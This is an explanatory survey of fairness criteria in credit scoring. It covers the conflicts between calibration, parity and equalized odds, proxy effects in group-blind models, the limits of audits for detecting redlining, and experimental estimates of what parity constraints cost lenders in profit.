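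The loss depends on how many decisions the lender changes and how far those applicants are from break-even. Both increase with the gap in approval rates. If the groups are the same size and their repayment probabilities are spread evenly near c, closing a gap twice as wide means changing twice as many decisions, for applicants who are on average twice as far from c, so the loss quadruples. In the earlier example with four bands, the loss rose only in proportion to the gap because everyone in a band was equally far from break-even.

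A difference in base rates usually produces a gap in approvals, because the group that repays less often tends to have fewer applicants above c. But the gap depends on how risk varies within each group. Suppose everyone in one group has a 9 percent risk of default, while half of another group has a 3 percent risk and the other half 15 percent. The base rates are equal, but a lender that accepts risks of up to 10 percent would approve all of the first group and only half of the second.

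These calculations count only immediate profit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that lending preferentially to minorities might eventually distribute wealth more productively, which could offset some of the loss to society, though not necessarily to the lender.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

A lender that gives up some profit for parity still cannot satisfy every other definition of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three requirements for a risk score. The first is strict calibration, meaning that predicted risks match actual default rates in each group. The second is that people who will repay have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who will default do too. The last two are versions of equalized odds for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that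 a score can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups default at the same rate.

One equation is enough to show why. Let d be the share of a group that defaults, x the average predicted risk of its repayers and y the average predicted risk of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average predicted risk equal to d, so

(1 − d)x + dy = d

which rearranges to 1 − y = x(1 − d)/d. In a group where 20 percent default, 1 − y must equal 4x. In a group where 40 percent default, it must equal 1.5x. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. A tolerance doesn't remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three requirements only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

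Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reaches a similar conclusion about tools that predict reoffending. Several common fairness criteria cannot all hold when the groups reoffend at different rates. In lending, suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group a would repay and 60 of 100 in group b. The lender approves 90 percent of the repayers in each group, and 90 percent of the people it approves in each group repay. It therefore approves 72 repayers and 8 of the 20 defaulters in group a, and 54 repayers and 6 of the 40 defaulters in group b. The share of defaulters approved is 40 percent in group a but only 15 percent in group b.

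*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a calibrated score can sometimes give equal error rates across groups at a single cutoff for everyone, and derives the exact conditions. This is consistent with the earlier theorems because calibration fixes the repayment rate at each score but not the mix of scores above the cutoff, so the approved members of one group can have safer scores on average than those of the other.

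If parity means equal average scores, it also conflicts with calibration whenever groups have different base rates, because a strictly calibrated score averages to each group's base rate. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes this conflict and adds that evaluations of fairness in credit tend to focus on parity. Separate cutoffs for each group avoid the conflict because they leave the scores unchanged. But when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, any lender's scores will fail at least one reasonable criterion, so failing a single criterion is weak evidence that a lender has done something wrong.

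### How a group-blind constraint misorders applicants

Separate cutoffs require the lender to use race or sex openly when it makes a decision. Some methods in the previous section avoid this by using the protected characteristic only to train the model. Lipton and colleagues argue that those methods are worse than separate cutoffs for both the lender and many applicants.

Their proof compares a rule that sets a separate cutoff for each group with any other rule that matches its approval rate in each group. With separate cutoffs, the lender approves the people in each group who are most likely to repay. The other rule must replace some of them with people who are less likely to repay, so it cannot be more accurate and is usually less accurate.

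A group-blind model's decisions depend on how well its proxies reveal each applicant's group. If they reveal it exactly, a flexible enough model can infer the group and make the same decisions as a lender with separate cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should be at least as legally suspect as one that uses the characteristic directly. If the proxies reveal the group only partly, the model favors applicants who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

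Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial hiring data on 2,000 people. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also had longer hair, which had no bearing on hiring. A group-blind model under a parity constraint nearly equalized the hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom that model would have rejected for too little experience.

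Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so they created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constrained model changed 43 decisions in the test data from admission to rejection, and 5 of those applicants were women. That is a small number, but the other inputs predicted sex poorly, with an AUC of 0.59. These weak proxies also limited how much the constraint could narrow the gap. The ratio of women's to men's admission rates rose from 71 percent to at most 78 percent, while separate cutoffs for men and women could raise it to about 100 percent and lower accuracy by less than one point.

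*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a policy would disadvantage some of the women it was meant to help. The model favored applicants to subfields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who wanted to study machine learning would therefore be at a disadvantage.

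In lending, ZIP code could have the same role as hair length. A constrained model that doesn't use race would make approval easier in mostly Black districts and harder elsewhere, so a Black applicant with a good record in a mostly White suburb could lose a loan. The lender would also have a reason to add inputs that predict race but not repayment, because they would let it meet the constraint while losing less profit.

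Lipton and colleagues also ran a test on data from 30,000 credit card customers, with sex as the protected characteristic. The constrained model's accuracy fell from 82 to 74 percent, and the ratio between the groups worsened slightly, from 88 to 85 percent. Separate cutoffs for men and women achieved full parity at the same 74 percent accuracy. This test is a poor guide to group-blind constraints in general, because Lipton and colleagues note that their method only approximates the constraint.

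### Whether outcome data can reveal redlining

Hardt and colleagues prove that a regulator who has only a lender's risk scores, its applicants' race and their repayment records cannot tell whether the lender uses a proxy for race or responds to a real difference in wealth. They construct two imaginary worlds, each with two groups of equal size. In both worlds, 88 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second repay their loans.

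In the first world, the lender has two inputs. X₁ is a proxy that matches the group exactly, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. X₂ is a record of financial activity, equal to Y plus random noise, and it is related to group only through repayment. The score that best predicts repayment is

R = X₁ + X₂

Two people with identical finances therefore get scores that are 2 points apart because of their group.

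In the second world, the lender has one input, X₃, which measures wealth. Repayment depends only on wealth, so the best score is R = X₃. Two people with the same wealth get the same score, but one group is wealthier on average.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that both worlds produce the same data. In each world, for example, the scores of the first group's repayers center on 2 and those of its defaulters on 0. The odds of repayment at any given score are also the same in both worlds. Any test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration, therefore gives the same result in both.

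An equalized odds constraint has the same limitation when used as a remedy. To satisfy it, the lender subtracts A from the score in both worlds. This removes the proxy in the first world, leaving only the financial record, but in the second it gives different scores to people with the same wealth. A regulator who knows the inputs still can't tell which world applies without also knowing what they measure and how they cause repayment. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a failed test should lead to further investigation and that a passed test does not prove fairness.

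A lender can also discriminate on purpose and still pass a calibration test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every White defendant before trial. In each racial group, 20 percent of defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants risk scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but gives every White defendant a score of 20 percent. The official then detains everyone who scores above 30 percent, so only Black defendants are detained even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

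Redlining works by ignoring information about the group that the lender wants to exclude. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that scores applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. Suppose a mostly Black district has 100 applicants, of whom 60 have a 5 percent risk of default and 40 have a 20 percent risk. The average is 11 percent. If the bank gives everyone that score and accepts risks of up to 10 percent, it refuses all 100, including 60 who met its standard. Its score is still calibrated if Black and White applicants within a neighborhood default at similar rates. An inexperienced developer who left out important inputs would get the same result unintentionally.

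Parity is better than calibration at detecting this, because refusing a whole Black district lowers the Black approval rate. But a gap in approval rates can also appear when a lender uses accurate scores and the same cutoff for everyone. The bank could also close the gap by making loans in other districts. Even if it had to make 60 loans in this one, it could not tell which 60 applicants were safe without using income and credit history. A random choice would include, on average, only 36 of the safe applicants and 24 of the risky ones. With that information, the bank could approve all 60 safe applicants and make money on them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the model itself as well as its decisions.

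Hardt and colleagues offer one reason a constraint might still help. A lender may not find it worthwhile to learn which members of a small group would repay. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve as large a share of that group's repayers as of any other group's, so poor predictions cost it money. Parity would create a similar incentive to predict well, since a lender that has to approve a set share of a group profits from choosing those who will repay.

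### What the loans do to borrowers

A default hurts the borrower as well as the lender. Liu and colleagues study this with a one-step model, in which the lender sets its cutoffs, borrowers repay or default, and their credit scores change. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. The expected change for someone who repays with probability p is

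75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Below that, the loan lowers the borrower's expected score.

As the lender approves more of a group, starting with the safest applicants, the group's average score rises at first and peaks when the next applicant has a two-thirds chance of repaying. Each further loan reduces the gain. If the lender continues far enough, the group ends up with a lower average score than if it had received no loans, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

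A lender without a constraint avoids loans that harm borrowers on average if it has more to lose from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, than the borrower does. When a default costs the lender four times what a repayment earns, it approves only applicants with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Some applicants with a chance between two-thirds and 80 percent would also benefit from a loan, so extra lending can help the group. Liu and colleagues prove that parity can produce this improvement but can also lower the cutoff too far. The risk is greatest for a small group, because its cutoff has to move furthest. If the groups make up 82 and 18 percent of applicants and parity raises the larger group's cutoff from 80 to 83 percent, it lowers the smaller group's to about 66 percent, just below the two-thirds chance of repayment at which loans begin to do more harm than good.

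Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on the 2003 TransUnion scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with a population that was 82 percent White and 18 percent Black. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, parity lowered the Black group's average score, but equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not. When a default cost ten times as much, no policy lowered it. At that ratio, a loan breaks even at a 91 percent chance of repayment, so the lender approves fewer White applicants, and parity therefore requires fewer loans to Black applicants.

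The simulation probably exaggerates the danger. It counts someone as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months. Hardt and colleagues note that people with an 18 percent chance of this had only about a 2 percent chance of defaulting on a new loan. Many of the defaults in the simulation would therefore have happened without the loan. The changes of 75 and 150 points are also assumptions. The model also assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant, which leaves out the harm of being denied a home or a car.

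Errors in measurement can strengthen the case for a constraint. If a lender systematically underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay, it lends that group too little. Liu and colleagues prove that a constraint then has more room to help before it causes harm. The lender that Coots and colleagues audited underestimated how likely women were to repay but overestimated how likely Black borrowers were, so this argument would support a constraint there only in favor of women.

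Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct policy for lenders that can predict how loans affect borrowers. The lender would decide how much profit to give up, then lend to the disadvantaged group until it reaches that limit or maximizes the group's average score. Because the lender wouldn't have to match the other group's approval rate, it would have no reason to lend beyond that point.

### Leveling down

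A lender can also reach parity by refusing more people in the group with the higher approval rate. This makes some applicants worse off and nobody better off, which is the leveling-down objection to equality in general. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that when risk differs between groups, lenders may have to treat low-risk members of one group as high-risk to satisfy such criteria, which can harm people in every group. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, equalized odds required the lender to be as inaccurate with every group as with the one it predicted worst, which made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of all races.

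Liu and colleagues proved that a profit-maximizing lender under demographic parity never approves a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than it would without the constraint. If the common approval rate were below the rate the lender would otherwise choose for that group, it would be rejecting profitable applicants in both groups and could make more money by raising the rate. Equal opportunity, by contrast, can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the lender was already approving a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's.

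The theorem's guarantee does not extend to the advantaged group, and some of its members lose loans that they would have repaid. The number who do depends largely on the sizes of the groups. If the disadvantaged group is small, the lender loses less by lending more to that group than by refusing many people in the larger one, so there is little leveling down. But in this situation the lender is also most likely to meet parity by making loans that lower borrowers' scores.

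The theorem also does not protect every member of the disadvantaged group. It assumes that the lender knows each applicant's risk and uses a separate cutoff for each group, but a group-blind model can reject people it would have accepted without the constraint, like the short-haired women. Narla's test on Lending Club data suggests that software can also miss the most profitable solution. Lipton and colleagues propose an extra rule that everyone in the disadvantaged group who qualified before the constraint must still qualify after it. Separate cutoffs can satisfy this rule.

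### Model multiplicity and the search for a fairer model

The proof that parity reduces profit assumes the best possible risk estimates, which no real lender has. Developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions for individuals, which is called model multiplicity. These models may differ only because the software used different random numbers or a different sample of past loans. If one has a smaller gap in approval rates between groups, the lender can choose it at no cost.

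Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate how far this could go in principle. They measure a model's usefulness as U, the share of repayers it approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves, where λ reflects the cost of a default. A perfect model has U = 1. They prove that another set of decisions with no gap in approvals and at least the same U exists if and only if the original U is no higher than

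U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of repayers and defaulters, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with b₁ the higher. The limit falls as the gap between the repayment rates widens.

In the example with four bands, a lender that could foresee every repayment would earn 16,100. If λ is set so that U equals profit as a share of that amount, U* is about 95 percent. The lender's actual profit of 5,750 is only 36 percent. It is therefore mathematically possible for the lender to reach parity without giving up profit, but doing so would require knowing who within each band will repay. If the lender knows only the bands, it must give up 750 in profit to reach parity. Laufer and colleagues likewise caution that a fairer set of decisions may exist even if no realistic model could produce it.

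They also prove that deciding whether a fairer alternative exists is NP-complete, even for a lender with complete information about its applicants, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This is a weak excuse for not searching, because with the same information a lender can efficiently get as close as it likes to the fairest possible set of decisions. A lender with only an ordinary sample of past loans may do less well.

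Checking a proposed alternative is also difficult, because a rule can do well on past data and fail on new applicants. Suppose a plaintiff offers a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data and everyone in its more recent data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. Developers normally catch this problem by testing a model on data that nobody used to build it, but Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such data because both sides have seen all of it. They propose that an alternative should count only if it is reasonable to expect it to be as accurate as the original on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to consider, among other things, whether the alternative is much more complex than the original and so more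 likely to fit only past data.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained a model up to 100 times with small random changes, chose the version with the smallest gap on one set of data and measured it on another. On a large income dataset, the search reduced the gap for random forests by about one percentage point and slightly increased U. For decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 points with no significant change in U. For logistic regression, it fell by 1.7 points, but U also fell. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search made no significant difference.

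When Laufer and colleagues retrained random forests on different samples of the income data, the version their search selected had the smallest gap on new data only 37 percent of the time. They therefore argue against penalizing a company merely because it considered and rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory.

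## Experiments on loan data: the measured cost in accuracy and profit

In experiments on loan data, equalizing approvals between groups has cost from nothing measurable to about a third of a lender's profit, and poorly chosen methods have cost more. The results vary mainly because the groups differed more in some datasets than in others and researchers made different assumptions about what a default costs. Only one of the experiments below has data on both race and who defaulted, and those data are from 2003.

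### Credit scores from 2003

For that experiment, Hardt and colleagues used the 301,536 TransUnion scores to calculate what a hypothetical lender would earn under five different rules. For each of four racial groups, they had the distribution of scores and the share of people who defaulted at each score. They had no incomes or loan terms, so the lender could only choose score cutoffs. They assumed that the lender breaks even on people with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. Under that assumption, approving someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

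| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A lender that ignored race would give up only 0.7 percent of the maximum profit, so race added very little to the information about risk already in the score. This lender is also the more realistic baseline, because fair lending law generally forbids setting a separate profit-maximizing cutoff for each race. Relative to this baseline, equal opportunity reduces profit by 6.5 percent and parity by 29.7 percent. The reduction under equalized odds is between those two, since it stops the lender from using the scores' greater accuracy for White borrowers.

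With one cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than their White or Asian counterparts. Under parity, they qualified more easily than the others. A lender that wanted to give all reliable borrowers the same chance would therefore stop short of parity, and would save about three-quarters of the cost of parity.

The 30 percent figure probably overstates what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account instead of on the new loan, partly because the higher default rate makes the differences between rules easier to see. They also required exact parity among four groups. The experiment is better evidence of how the constraints rank than of how much each would cost.

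### Seven datasets and eight methods

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) measured profit on seven sets of loan records from several countries. The sets ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 loans, with default rates from 4 to 33 percent. They treated applicants under 25 as the protected group because earlier research on one credit dataset had found the widest gap in repayment at that age. They applied eight methods of reducing disparities and compared each with an unconstrained model on loans held out from training.

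The profit estimate assumes that a repaid loan earns 26.64 percent of the amount lent. After a default, the lender has a 55 percent chance of losing nothing, a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and a 35 percent chance of a partial loss, with every size of partial loss equally likely. The average loss after a default is therefore 27.5 percent, about the same as the gain from a repayment, so a loan breaks even at a repayment probability of about 51 percent. The formula also deducts the interest that a lender misses by refusing someone who would have repaid, which makes refusals look more expensive than they would in a lender's accounts.

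The table gives the average change relative to the unconstrained model.

| Method | Profit | Approval gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −23.0% | −66.0% | −3.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | −10.6% | −5.3% | +0.8% |
| Prejudice remover | −4.3% | −11.5% | +0.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −13.9% | −9.4% | −0.2% |
| Meta fair algorithm | −7.3% | +7.5% | −3.0% |
| Reject option classification | −30.7% | −74.8% | −8.6% |
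| Equalized odds cutoffs | −59.7% | −25.8% | −16.2% |
| Platt scaling by group | −27.0% | +85.3% | −0.5% |

Only two methods closed most of the gap in approvals, and both were expensive. Reject option classification takes applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is close to 50 percent, approves those in the disadvantaged group and refuses the rest. It closed three-quarters of the gap and cost 31 percent of profit. Reweighing closed two-thirds of the gap and cost 23 percent of profit. Reweighing changed no decisions in the four-band example. It probably had more effect here because real applicants are spread continuously around the cutoff, so even a small change in predicted risk moves some of them across it.

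The prejudice remover penalizes a model during training if its predictions reveal the applicant's group. It cost the least but closed only about a ninth of the gap. The disparate impact remover adjusts the inputs until they no longer differ between groups. It cost more and closed even less of the gap.

Some methods reduced profit and widened the gaps between groups. Platt scaling, which recalibrates the score separately for each group, nearly doubled the approval gap. Equalized odds processing cut profit by 60 percent and widened the gap in error rates, which it is designed to close, by 11 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues advise lenders to avoid the equalized odds method because reject option classification did better on every measure.

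They also estimated how much profit a lender would lose by using the best available model at each level of disparity, measured as the average of the approval-rate gaps among repayers and among defaulters. Reducing disparity below 20 percentage points cost 4.9 percent of profit, while eliminating it cost more than 35 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable extent at fairly low cost. But 20 points is a wide gap. A lender could come close to meeting that limit while approving 80 percent of older repayers and 60 percent of younger ones, a ratio of only 0.75.

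This result is about error rates, but it is probably a fair guide to the cost of parity too, because the tested models ranked almost the same by error-rate gap as by approval gap (correlation 0.95).

The cost also varied widely between datasets. On the smallest, where 30 percent of borrowers defaulted, profit among the best models ranged from roughly 3.5 to 6.5 cents per euro lent, depending on how much disparity they allowed. On the largest, it stayed between roughly 3.7 and 3.9 cents. Only 8 percent of those borrowers defaulted and about 4 percent were under 25, so even large changes in how the lender treated the younger group had little effect on total profit.

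### Mortgages to women and men

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) found no measurable loss of accuracy from a parity constraint. They matched 9,195 loans from 2018 across public mortgage records, which include the borrower's sex, and Freddie Mac's records of who fell at least 90 days behind. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.724 and an accuracy of 0.719 both with and without the constraint.

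The unconstrained model already approved women and men at similar rates, so the constraint had almost no gap to correct. Among these borrowers, 93.1 percent of women and 93.2 percent of men repaid, and their average credit scores were about one point apart. This result is therefore weak evidence about the cost of parity between groups with different repayment rates.

Unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence of unchanged profit. A lender that approved everyone in this dataset would have been right 93 percent of the time, far more often than either model, but it wouldn't have been a better lender, because it would have approved every borrower who defaulted.

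Fang and colleagues mainly studied what happens to people after a refusal. For each person the model refused, they calculated the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval, such as a higher income or a smaller loan, and weighted each change by its difficulty. Even under parity, refused women were further from approval than refused men, so equal approval rates can still leave the two groups with unequal chances of being approved next time. Adding a penalty for this difference to the model's training cut the difference by more than half, while the lender's interest revenue and its return relative to risk fell modestly.

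### Constraints on average scores

Two other recent experiments constrained a model's average scores instead of its approvals, which makes the fitting much easier. Choi, Hong and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fairness in Financial AI Models through Constraint-Based Bias Mitigation*, used data from Korea Credit Information Services and considered characteristics such as sex, age and nationality. Their target was an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.8. Ordinary fitting methods can't easily work with that ratio, so they limited the covariance between an applicant's group, z, and the applicant's distance from the cutoff, d:

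minimize L(θ) subject to |Cov(z, d)| ≤ c

L(θ) is the model's prediction loss, and a smaller c makes the constraint stricter. If a share q of applicants belongs to the protected group, the covariance equals

q(1 − q) × (average d in the group − average d outside it)

The constraint therefore brings the two average distances together, but it does not guarantee equal approval rates. Two groups can have the same average even if one group's scores cluster just above the cutoff and the other's are spread widely on both sides of it.

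Choi and colleagues also reversed the problem, minimizing the covariance while letting the prediction loss exceed that of the best unconstrained model by at most a chosen fraction r. This version suits a lender that has decided how much predictive performance it will give up. Setting r to zero gives the smallest covariance possible without worsening the fit on the training data. They report that the models with a fairness constraint balanced fairness and accuracy better than an ordinary logistic regression.

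In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) tested a stricter method on 2,102 loans backed by the US Small Business Administration. They required average scores to be almost equal between rural and other businesses, and between new and established businesses. One way to do this is to adjust the model's scores as little as possible after training. With a single pair of groups, the smallest adjustment raises every score in one group by the same amount and lowers every score in the other by the same amount, with a larger change for the smaller group. This keeps the order of applicants within each group, so it has the same effect as giving the groups separate cutoffs.

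Troxell and colleagues instead built the adjustment into the model as its final layer, so that the rest of the model could adapt to it during training. Over 25 repetitions, this gave an AUC that was on average 1.5 percent higher than making the adjustment after training. A third approach, a very heavy penalty for unequal averages, made the model give every business the same prediction and reduced the AUC by about 45 percent. All three approaches satisfied the constraint. The comparison indicates how much a bad choice of method can lower the AUC, but not how much the constraint itself lowers it, because there are no results for an unconstrained model.

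The built-in layer adjusts a batch of scores together, so a business's score depends partly on which others are in its batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues use a penalty that rises after an unequal batch and falls after a more equal one, which keeps the average gap small over time. As a result, the same business could get a different score depending on when it applied.

### When the gap is already small

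Of Narla's two tests on lending data, the Lending Club test grouped borrowers by income, and the other grouped 15,845 farm loans by type of business, such as partnership or corporation. Neither test grouped people by race.

In both, approvals were nearly equal before the adjustment. A lender that relied on the unconstrained Lending Club model would have approved more than 96 percent of every income group, so the adverse impact ratio would have been above 0.96. The ratio of 2.8 was so high only because it compared predicted defaults, which were rare. The adjustment therefore greatly increased refusals to close a gap of roughly 2 percentage points.

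The farm loans followed the same pattern. The share of businesses predicted to default rose from about 2 percent to between 16 and 19 percent, although only 5 percent defaulted. The largest gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Narla tested four combinations of model and dataset in which the gap started below 5 points, all of them in lending, and the constraint widened the gap in three.

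Narla did not calculate the loss in accuracy for either lending dataset, so these figures don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by equalizing approval rates. They suggest that a lender should measure the gap in approvals before trying to fix it. The tests outside lending also show that the loss in accuracy can depend heavily on the type of model. On one set of law school records, three models closed 96 to 97 percent of the gap. Two lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the third, a random forest, lost one.

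### Searches for less discriminatory models

A lender can also look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues tried random retraining, which can't establish that no better model exists. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) that treats the search as an optimization problem. The method finds the linear model with the smallest disparity that meets the lender's business requirements. It can also establish that no linear model meets those requirements and reduces the disparity.

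A conclusive answer would be useful in a disparate-impact case, but it would hold only for linear models and for the requirements the lender had chosen. Those requirements can decide the result. In the experiments by Kozodoi and colleagues, the prejudice remover narrowed the approval gap and slightly raised the AUC, but it reduced profit by 4.3 percent. It would therefore have been a fairer model with no loss to a lender that defined its business need as predictive performance, but not to one that defined it as profit.

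Samad and colleagues suggest that a lender with few resources start by comparing different types of model instead of testing many versions of one. They tried five types on mortgage applications from 2021: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbors (which copies the outcomes of similar past cases), and naive Bayes (which treats each input as separate evidence). They simulated a lender with $1 billion that approved applicants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, until the money ran out.

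The type of model affected the gap between Black and White applicants on one measure of errors, which was 5 percentage points with k-nearest neighbors and 24 with the random forest. The random forest was the most accurate, at a little over 67 percent, and without race as an input it had the highest expected return. It also refused a larger share of Black applicants than most of the other models. Naive Bayes with race as an input refused the smallest share but earned less. Samad and colleagues conclude that no type of model is best for every lender.

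This comparison's estimates of financial return are weak. The public mortgage records do not include repayment, so Samad and colleagues assumed that every applicant lenders had approved would repay and every applicant they had refused would default. They then calculated the expected return as the amount due multiplied by the model's accuracy, without subtracting losses on defaults. The results show that types of model can differ widely in their disparities, but they do not show what switching would cost a lender.

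Most of the people who wrote the paper work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had previously tested a constraint that matches the distribution of scores across groups. They report that the constraint reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13 percent and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 percent, without making the system less accurate. Most of the disparity in approvals remained, so the result is closer to the prejudice remover's than to parity.

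### Why the costs differ

Much of the variation in cost comes from differences in repayment between the groups. Women and men in the linked mortgage data repaid at almost the same rate, and Fang and colleagues detected no cost from parity. Repayment differed much more between the racial groups in the 2003 scores, and parity reduced profit by 30 percent. These results also come from different datasets, and the same constraint could cost one lender little and another a lot if they serve different applicants.

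The loss from a default also matters, because it determines which applicants are profitable to lend to. In the four-band example, a default cost four times what a repayment earned, and parity reduced profit by 13 percent. If a default cost only as much as a repayment earned, which is close to what Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, all four bands would be profitable. The lender would approve everyone, so there would be no gap to close. If a default cost nine times what a repayment earned, only the 95 percent band would be profitable. The lender would approve 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B and earn 3,000. Closing this narrower gap would cost 1,000, or 33 percent of profit. The share is larger than in the original example because the applicants whose decisions change are further from break-even and there is less profit to begin with.

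The cost also depends heavily on how large a gap is allowed to remain. When applicants are spread evenly around break-even, closing half the gap costs only a quarter as much as closing all of it. The experiments by Kozodoi and colleagues fit this pattern: a loose limit cost about 5 percent of profit, and complete equality cost over 35 percent.

Results also depend on how good the lender's model was before the constraint. The next table uses the same 2,000 applicants and the original loss of 40 per default, but varies what the lender knows about them.

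| What the lender knows | Profit without a constraint | Approval gap | Profit with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 500 | None | 500 |
| Only each applicant's group | 2,250 | 100 points | 500 |
| Each applicant's repayment band | 5,750 | 30 points | 5,000 |
| Exactly who will repay | 16,100 | 8 points | 15,300 |

A lender that knows nothing about individuals approves everyone, because the average applicant has an 80.5 percent chance of repaying. This satisfies parity at no cost, but only because the lender's model can't tell applicants apart. With perfect predictions, parity would cost 800, about as much as with the four bands but only 5 percent of profit. Equal opportunity would cost nothing, because the lender would already be approving everyone who would repay. This is why Hardt and colleagues expect the cost of equal opportunity to fall as predictions improve.

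The second row shows a form of redlining, in which a lender that can see only an applicant's group, or a district that reveals it, approves all of A and none of B. Parity alone would cost this lender 78 percent of its profit. If it also collected enough information to sort applicants into the four bands, it could equalize approvals and earn 5,000, more than twice its original profit. The gain would come from the information, and the lender could earn another 750 without the constraint. An experiment that improves a weak model while adding a constraint can therefore make the constraint look free or even profitable. To isolate the cost, researchers have to compare two models built from the same information for the same purpose.

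A small loss of accuracy can come with a large loss of profit. In tests by Kozodoi and colleagues, adversarial debiasing lowered the AUC by 0.2 percent and profit by 13.9 percent. The disparate impact remover raised the AUC but still lowered profit by more than a tenth. The AUC measures how well a model ranks all applicants, including those the lender would approve or refuse under any model, while profit depends on which applicants fall on each side of the cutoff. Simple accuracy is also a poor guide to profit because it counts refusing a good borrower and accepting a defaulter as equally bad. Most recent experiments report only accuracy or AUC, so they can't show how much a constraint would cost a lender.

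### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders see repayment only on the loans they make, so the linked mortgage data contain no refused applicants. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that real lenders had approved all of their "rejected" women and men. Repayment records from Lending Club and the Small Business Administration also leave out refused applicants. Experiments on such data can measure what happens when a lender refuses some of its existing borrowers, but not what happens when it approves people it used to refuse, which is the main way a constraint would help a disadvantaged group.

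This can make parity look much cheaper than it is. The lender in the four-band example lent to 700 people in A, of whom 91 percent repaid, and to 400 in B, of whom 90 percent repaid. The two groups look almost identical in its records, although 84.5 percent of all applicants in A and 76.5 percent in B would have repaid. Every loan in the records was worth making, so a researcher who used them to design the most profitable model would approve everyone. The researcher would find no gap in approvals and conclude that parity was free, when it would cost the lender 750. The nearly equal repayment rates of women and men in the mortgage data may partly reflect the same kind of selection.

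The error can also go the other way. If the lender had discriminated by approving only the 95 percent band in B, it would have refused 200 people in the next band who were worth lending to. Approving them would close 20 points of the gap and add 500 to profit. But the records would contain no borrowers from B in that band, so a researcher could only assume that such people repay as often as similar members of A. A constraint may therefore cost least, or even make money, where past discrimination was worst, but ordinary loan records provide the least evidence of this in those cases.

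Refused applicants may be better or worse risks than the data suggests, which also depends on what the original lender knew. For example, a loan officer might have turned someone down because of an unstable job that was never recorded in the data. If that person otherwise resembled successful borrowers, a model would underestimate the risk. Kozodoi and colleagues cite research finding that models trained only on accepted applicants can overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups.

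The 2003 credit scores avoid part of the difficulty. Credit bureaus record defaults on all of a person's accounts, so the data can include people whom a particular lender would have refused. But the outcome is no longer repayment of the loan in question, and people without a credit record are still missing. Recorded defaults can also mislead for other reasons. Fang and colleagues caution that borrowers who took out mortgages in 2018 were still repaying them when COVID-era relief let many people pause payments, which disrupted the reporting of missed payments.

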